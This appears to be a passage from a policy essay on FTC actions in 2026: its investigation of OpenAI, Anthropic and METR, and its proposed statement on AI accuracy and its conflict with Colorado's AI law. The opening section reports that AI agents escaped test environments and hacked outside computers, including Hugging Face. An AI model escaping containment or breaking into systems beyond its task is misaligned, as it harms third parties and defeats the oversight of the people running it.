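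### The investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR

On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. It had opened the investigation that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Anthropic and OpenAI had both reported that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped test environments and attacked outside computers. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that the investigation began before the best-known incident, in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A senior official quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) said the attack had made the matter more urgent.

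On October 14 the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reported that each was more than 50 pages long. The FTC asked for marketing materials, privacy policies, and documents about security incidents and safeguards. On October 26 it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An FTC spokesperson told Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, that individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not name them. These demands are not accusations, and the FTC has announced no complaint against either company.

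METR is a more surprising subject because it is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and sells nothing to consumers. The FTC Act generally does not cover genuine nonprofits, though the agency can seek evidence from them. METR has evaluated models from both companies, so the FTC may want it mainly as a witness.

The timing also raises suspicion of a political motive. The FTC demanded the testimony on the day Anthropic began pitching its shares to investors, and Anthropic warned investors that it expected disproportionate government scrutiny. Ferguson co-chairs the president's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. But OpenAI received the same kind of document demand, and any consumer protection agency would have reason to ask about the incidents.

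At a Reuters event on September 25, Ferguson objected to describing AI agents as people, which he thought helped companies avoid blame. "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," he said, nobody would ask what to do about the tool. He suggested that developers who instruct agents during cybersecurity tests should be liable if the agents hack someone. PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026) reports that he applied the same principle to businesses that use agents.

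Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, contrasts these remarks with the Rytr dissent and sees a shift in the administration's message. The tone has changed from giving the industry "space to realize its full potential," but the legal positions are easier to reconcile, because in both situations Ferguson would blame whoever used the tool. Rytr sold a tool to customers who might misuse it, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic were running their own agents when the incidents happened.

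His principle is less helpful when a customer gives an agent an innocent task and the agent breaks into a computer to complete it. Ferguson has said that the business using the agent cannot escape responsibility, but that leaves open whether the developer shares it. The knowledge test in the Rytr order doesn't settle this either, because it depends on whether the supplier had reason to expect a customer to break the law, and this customer never meant to.

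Section 5 has one advantage over hacking law here, which is that the FTC does not have to prove intent. Zweifel-Keegan cites testimony by Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, that the main federal hacking statute requires a person to access a computer intentionally, which is hard to show when an agent did it unprompted. If the documents show that a company advertised safeguards it did not have, the FTC could bring an ordinary deception case. Zweifel-Keegan adds that the FTC could also enforce the voluntary safety commitments that leading developers made at the White House in September, if the developers fail to keep them.

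An unfairness case over the incidents themselves would be harder to bring. The FTC would have to show substantial injury to consumers, and the known victims include businesses such as Hugging Face. Ferguson rejected the Rytr complaint partly because it relied on harm that might have happened, and the developers' lawyers can now cite his reasoning in their defense.

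## From platform censorship to AI accuracy

Ferguson read Section 5 narrowly when he cancelled the Rytr order, but he has read it much more broadly in his campaign against political bias at technology companies. The campaign began in February 2025 with a public inquiry into how platforms treat their users. By July 2026 the FTC had proposed a policy under which an AI developer could break the law by secretly steering its model away from accurate answers, even if it did so to comply with a state anti-discrimination law.

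### The inquiry into technology platforms

The inquiry was the FTC's first policy initiative under Ferguson, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Takes Step to End “Tyranny of Big Tech” with RFI*. The agency asked the public for examples of censorship, by which it meant platforms denying or degrading people's access because of their opinions or affiliations, including things they had done off the platform. This covered bans, "demonetizing" (cutting off a user's income from posts) and "shadow banning" (making posts harder to find without telling their author). The FTC defined platforms so broadly that ride-sharing apps and almost any other internet service qualified. But the inquiry was about how these companies treated their users, not about AI models as such.

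The main legal theory was deception. A platform that publishes moderation rules and then removes posts that comply with them has arguably broken a promise to its users. The FTC also asked about injuries that might make moderation unfair, including harm to people who never got to see a removed post. On competition, it asked whether platforms had colluded, or had attracted users with permissive rules and tightened them after gaining market power.

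Critics replied that the First Amendment protects moderation. In 2024 the Supreme Court had compared platforms that select and arrange posts to newspapers choosing what to print. *The FTC's Probe Into 'Potentially Illegal' Content Moderation Is a Blatant Assault* (Sullum, 2025) describes some of the complaints the FTC received. One person had quit Facebook after it restricted their posts about Donald Trump and Covid-19 vaccines as "misinformation," and missed seeing family news. To decide whether Facebook had broken its own rules, the FTC might have to judge whether those posts were false.

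Ferguson had tried to answer this objection at a conference in March 2025. He said the FTC was not "the censorship police" but was looking for "exercises of market power that might reveal themselves in censorship," according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC’s Ferguson Says Tech Censorship Practices May Violate Antitrust Law* (2025). A company without serious rivals can treat its customers badly because they have nowhere else to go, so arbitrary bans might be a symptom of monopoly, as high prices can be.

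The antitrust argument is better than the slogan about the "tyranny of Big Tech" suggests, since media companies have to obey antitrust law like anyone else. But the FTC would have to prove that a platform had market power and had abused it. Ashkhen Kazaryan, of the research group the Future of Free Speech, told the agency that users could choose among platforms with different rules, such as Bluesky and Truth Social. The antitrust argument also doesn't support the deception theory, which doesn't depend on market power.

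Sullum also noted that Ferguson wanted platforms to treat all opinions equally, but the law of deception only requires them to be honest about what they do. A platform that openly discriminated against conservatives would not be deceiving anyone. For the same reason, the FTC's AI policy would not reach a company that was open about its AI's bias.

### How the complaint reached AI

AI developers make choices that resemble moderation, such as which requests a chatbot should refuse and which sources it should trust. Holyoak and Ferguson raised the possibility of AI censorship in January 2025. That July, Trump took up a related complaint in an order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government," which applies to models the government buys. In a joint comment to the FTC, the digital rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) pointed out that the order lists ideas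 the administration objects to, including critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism.

Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on December 11, 2025, applied to more than government purchases. It directed the FTC to issue a policy statement explaining how the ban on deception applies to AI models and when it overrides state laws that require changes to the models' "truthful outputs." Trump singled out Colorado's law against "algorithmic discrimination." His AI adviser, David Sacks, called such laws "ideological meddling," according to Tech Policy Press' *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology*.

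A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, and Congress had not passed a statute overriding state AI rules. The administration therefore needed an existing federal law that might override them, and it chose Section 5.

### The FTC's argument

On July 1, 2026, Ferguson and Meador voted 2–0 to propose the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). They began with advertising, writing that AI companies have told customers, explicitly and implicitly, that their systems produce the best output reasonably achievable with current technology. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) gives two of their examples: Anthropic describes Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure," and xAI calls Grok a "truth-seeking AI companion."

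The commissioners then argued that customers have come to expect accuracy. People ask chatbots about their health, money and relationships, and "truth and accuracy are in many cases implicit objectives" of their questions, according to a passage quoted by TechFreedom (2026). The commissioners also cited a Forbes column about Anthropic's research for the finding that users accept answers without further checking more than 90 percent of the time. Even if the figure is right, it shows that people rarely check answers, and it is weaker evidence of what they think a developer has promised them.

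From these two premises, the commissioners concluded that a company probably deceives its customers if it deliberately steers a model toward an undisclosed aim they would not expect. One example was a developer who trains a model to correct "historical injustices" when answering factual questions. They also mentioned companies that pursue "so-called 'equity'" or give in to public pressure over politically sensitive answers. They excluded ordinary hallucinations, the false answers a model gives because of its technical limits. A company could still be liable for misrepresenting how often its model hallucinates, as Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) notes.

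As in any deception case, the company's motive is irrelevant. A developer that secretly steers its model to comply with a state law is in the same position as one that secretly steers it out of conviction.

A company can avoid liability by telling customers that its system puts other aims ahead of what they asked for. It can't bury this in the terms of service, and the more the system departs from what people expect, the more prominent and persistent the notice has to be. The commissioners gave little guidance on what notice would be enough, according to Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*.

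This goes well beyond the FTC's earlier cases about AI claims. In Workado, the agency could compare the company's advertised accuracy with test results. Under the new policy, it would often have to infer what a company had promised from its general marketing, then work out what the model would have answered without the steering.

### Why the FTC named Colorado

Colorado's original law, passed in 2024, required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems used in important decisions. In his order, Trump accused the law of making companies "embed ideological bias" in their models. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* observes that the law did not expressly require this. A developer worried about liability might well have adjusted its model anyway.

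Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the law in federal court on April 9, 2026. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, arguing that the law compelled developers to discriminate and so violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. In May, Colorado repealed the law and replaced it with one that focuses on disclosure and consumers' rights when companies use automated systems to make decisions about them. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

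Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the Colorado law that had provoked Trump's order no longer existed by the time the FTC published its proposal. The commissioners acknowledged in a footnote that Colorado had "materially revised" the law, but thought the new version "poses many of the same concerns." According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), they were concerned about a provision that could make AI companies liable for discrimination arising from their customers' use of a system.

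Federal law overrides, or preempts, a state law that conflicts with it. The commissioners conceded that the FTC Act does not expressly preempt state law. They argued that it implicitly preempts any state law that requires a company to deceive its customers, because such a law "obviously conflicts" with Section 5.

### A lending model under the policy

Lenders are among the companies the policy could affect most. Consumer Finance Monitor warned in *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026) that the policy could change how financial firms use AI. Suppose a developer sells small lenders a model that predicts whether applicants will repay a loan, and advertises it as highly accurate. The model predicts that 90 percent of applicants from one ethnic group will repay, but only 80 percent from another, so lenders reject more people from the second group. Worried about being sued in Colorado, the developer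 quietly adjusts the model to predict 90 percent for both.

On the FTC's reasoning, the lenders paid for the best available prediction, but the developer aimed for equal results instead without telling them. The omission was material if the lenders would have chosen another product had they known. Colorado's law is no defense, but the developer would have been safe if it had clearly told the lenders what it had done.

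Whether the lenders were worse off depends on how many applicants in the second group would have repaid. If 80 percent would have, the adjusted model is wrong by ten percentage points and the lenders will lose money on loans they thought were safer. If 90 percent would have, the original model was wrong, perhaps because its training data contained few borrowers from that group, and the adjustment made it more accurate. The true figure can be hard to establish because lenders rarely learn whether the people they turned away would have repaid.

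The ACLU (2026) argued that bias often makes models less accurate, because their training data leaves people out or reflects past discrimination. It cited a LinkedIn algorithm that had promoted men over women because men looked for jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified. It also cited the FTC's own case against RealPage, whose tenant-screening tool had wrongly linked some applicants to criminal records. These examples show that the FTC cannot assume an adjusted model is less accurate. They do not show that every adjustment improves accuracy, and the one in the first version of the lending case clearly would not.

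The commissioners wrote that reasonable consumers would not expect an AI system to produce content that the First Amendment clearly does not protect. The ACLU also replied that the First Amendment does not protect discrimination in lending or hiring, so by the FTC's own logic consumers should not expect a model to discriminate. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, argued that a company is more likely to deceive people by ignoring state AI laws than by following them. This argument is convincing for a lender in Colorado, which would want a model it can lawfully use, but less so for a lender in another state that receives the same adjusted model without being told about the adjustment.

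### What would an accurate chatbot be?

A lending model's predictions can be checked against whether borrowers repay their loans. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argued that accuracy becomes "incoherent" when applied to a chatbot as a whole, though individual statements can be true or false. Developers first train a language model to predict text, which teaches it patterns in what people have written, including their mistakes. They then train it to answer questions and follow instructions, often by having people rate its responses. Both stages involve choices about what a good answer is, so there is no neutral original model that a developer could be accused of distorting. Lawyers at ZwillGen made much the same objection in *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026).

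The FTC's clearest example is a developer that advertises a model as truthful while secretly training it to give a false date for a battle. The absence of a neutral baseline would be a poor excuse in that case. Most real disputes are less clear. A chatbot asked why one group earns less than another has to choose among causes and studies, and two honest developers could train it to answer differently. The commissioners did not define where ordinary safety training ends and ideological steering begins.

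Critics also doubted that AI companies had made the promise the FTC attributes to them. In a comment published by TechFreedom, Sayyed (2026) considered much of the quoted marketing "puffery," boasts too vague for customers to take literally. The lines he discussed included "Like an expert in your pocket." He objected to combining different companies' slogans into a single promise binding the whole industry. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF added that the FTC had cited no survey of what consumers expect. Free Press (2026), a media advocacy group, contrasted the policy with the agency's earlier cases, which concerned specific deceptive claims.

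The FTC does not always need a survey to establish what an advertisement claims, since it can infer reasonably clear claims from the advertisement itself. It would therefore have a much better case against a company that promised political neutrality than against one that called its chatbot a "thinking partner."

### The government as judge of accuracy

Commenters on the AI proposal raised the same objection that Ferguson's platform inquiry had drawn. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF asked the FTC to imagine the same policy applied to newspapers. An agency would announce that readers expect the truth, then require any paper it considered ideologically slanted to change its editing or print a permanent disclaimer. The groups also thought the proposal was politically one-sided, because its examples of distortion included correcting "historical injustices" and pursuing "equity."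 A later commission could use the same power against a model's answers on climate science or vaccines.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that shares the administration's concern about state AI laws, joined critics on the left. It told the FTC that the agency's own approach also raised "significant First Amendment questions." Ferguson had objected to platforms deciding which posts about Covid-19 were true, but his proposal could require the FTC to decide whether a chatbot's answers are true.

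The FTC's best defense is that it would not ban any answer, and a developer could build a model with any politics as long as it disclosed them. Arguing separately for disclosure laws, the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, wrote that the government should not set a model's "ideological dial," but that "the American people deserve to know where the dial is set." The think tank FDD told the FTC in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) that the integrity of AI systems is a consumer protection issue because people now rely on them for financial, legal and medical help.

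Those are good reasons to want more disclosure, but the government has more freedom to make companies state plain facts about their products than to make them take a position on a political controversy. A notice that a model "puts equity ahead of accuracy" would require a developer to describe its own work in terms it might reject. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF suggested that a requirement to publish system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot, might survive a legal challenge, because the text already exists and users could judge it for themselves. Publishing the prompts would serve the FTC's stated purpose better than a disclaimer, though it would not reveal steering done during training.

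### Can Section 5 override state law?

The claim about Colorado is the weakest part of the proposal. Because a policy statement isn't binding, the FTC would have to persuade a judge that Section 5 itself conflicts with the state law. Since 2024, judges have had to interpret ambiguous federal statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading. They presume that Congress did not mean to displace state law, and Tech Policy Press' *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority Is Limited* argues that Section 5 is unlikely to overcome that presumption. The FTC also often works with states, which have their own consumer protection laws.

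The commissioners also undermined the claim by allowing disclosure. One kind of conflict exists when a company cannot obey both laws. But the developer in the lending example could adjust its model for Colorado and tell lenders it had done so, which Steptoe described as a way to comply with both. To show such a conflict, the FTC would need a state law that requires the adjustment and prohibits the company from disclosing it, and it has not identified one. The FTC could instead argue that a state law obstructs the purpose of Section 5, but that purpose is to prevent deception, and an honest notice would do that.

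Free-market groups were as skeptical as civil rights groups. ICLE, which applies economics to legal questions, argued that state AI laws do not make it impossible to comply with the FTC Act. In a March letter, before the proposal came out, TechFreedom (2026) reminded the administration of a principle from Trump's first term, that "guidance may not be used as a substitute for rulemaking." Ferguson had made a similar complaint about Khan's use of nonbinding statements. The ACLU quoted his September 2025 promise, made when the FTC abandoned Khan's ban on noncompete agreements, to "leave the legislating to the people’s representatives in Congress and in the States."

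### Where the policy and the Colorado law stand

The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organizations asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal, as did the three digital rights groups. The comment period closed on July 31, 2026. At the end of August, the Federal Register still listed the statement as proposed, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted, changed or dropped it since.

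Colorado's new law is also on hold in practice. On April 27 a federal court ordered the state's attorney general not to enforce the original law, or any law amending it, until the state finished writing its rules and the court ruled in xAI's case. Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the attorney general scheduled a hearing on the proposed rules for October 26 and that enforcement was still suspended that month. Until Colorado can enforce its law, a court has little reason to decide whether a developer can obey both the state and the FTC.
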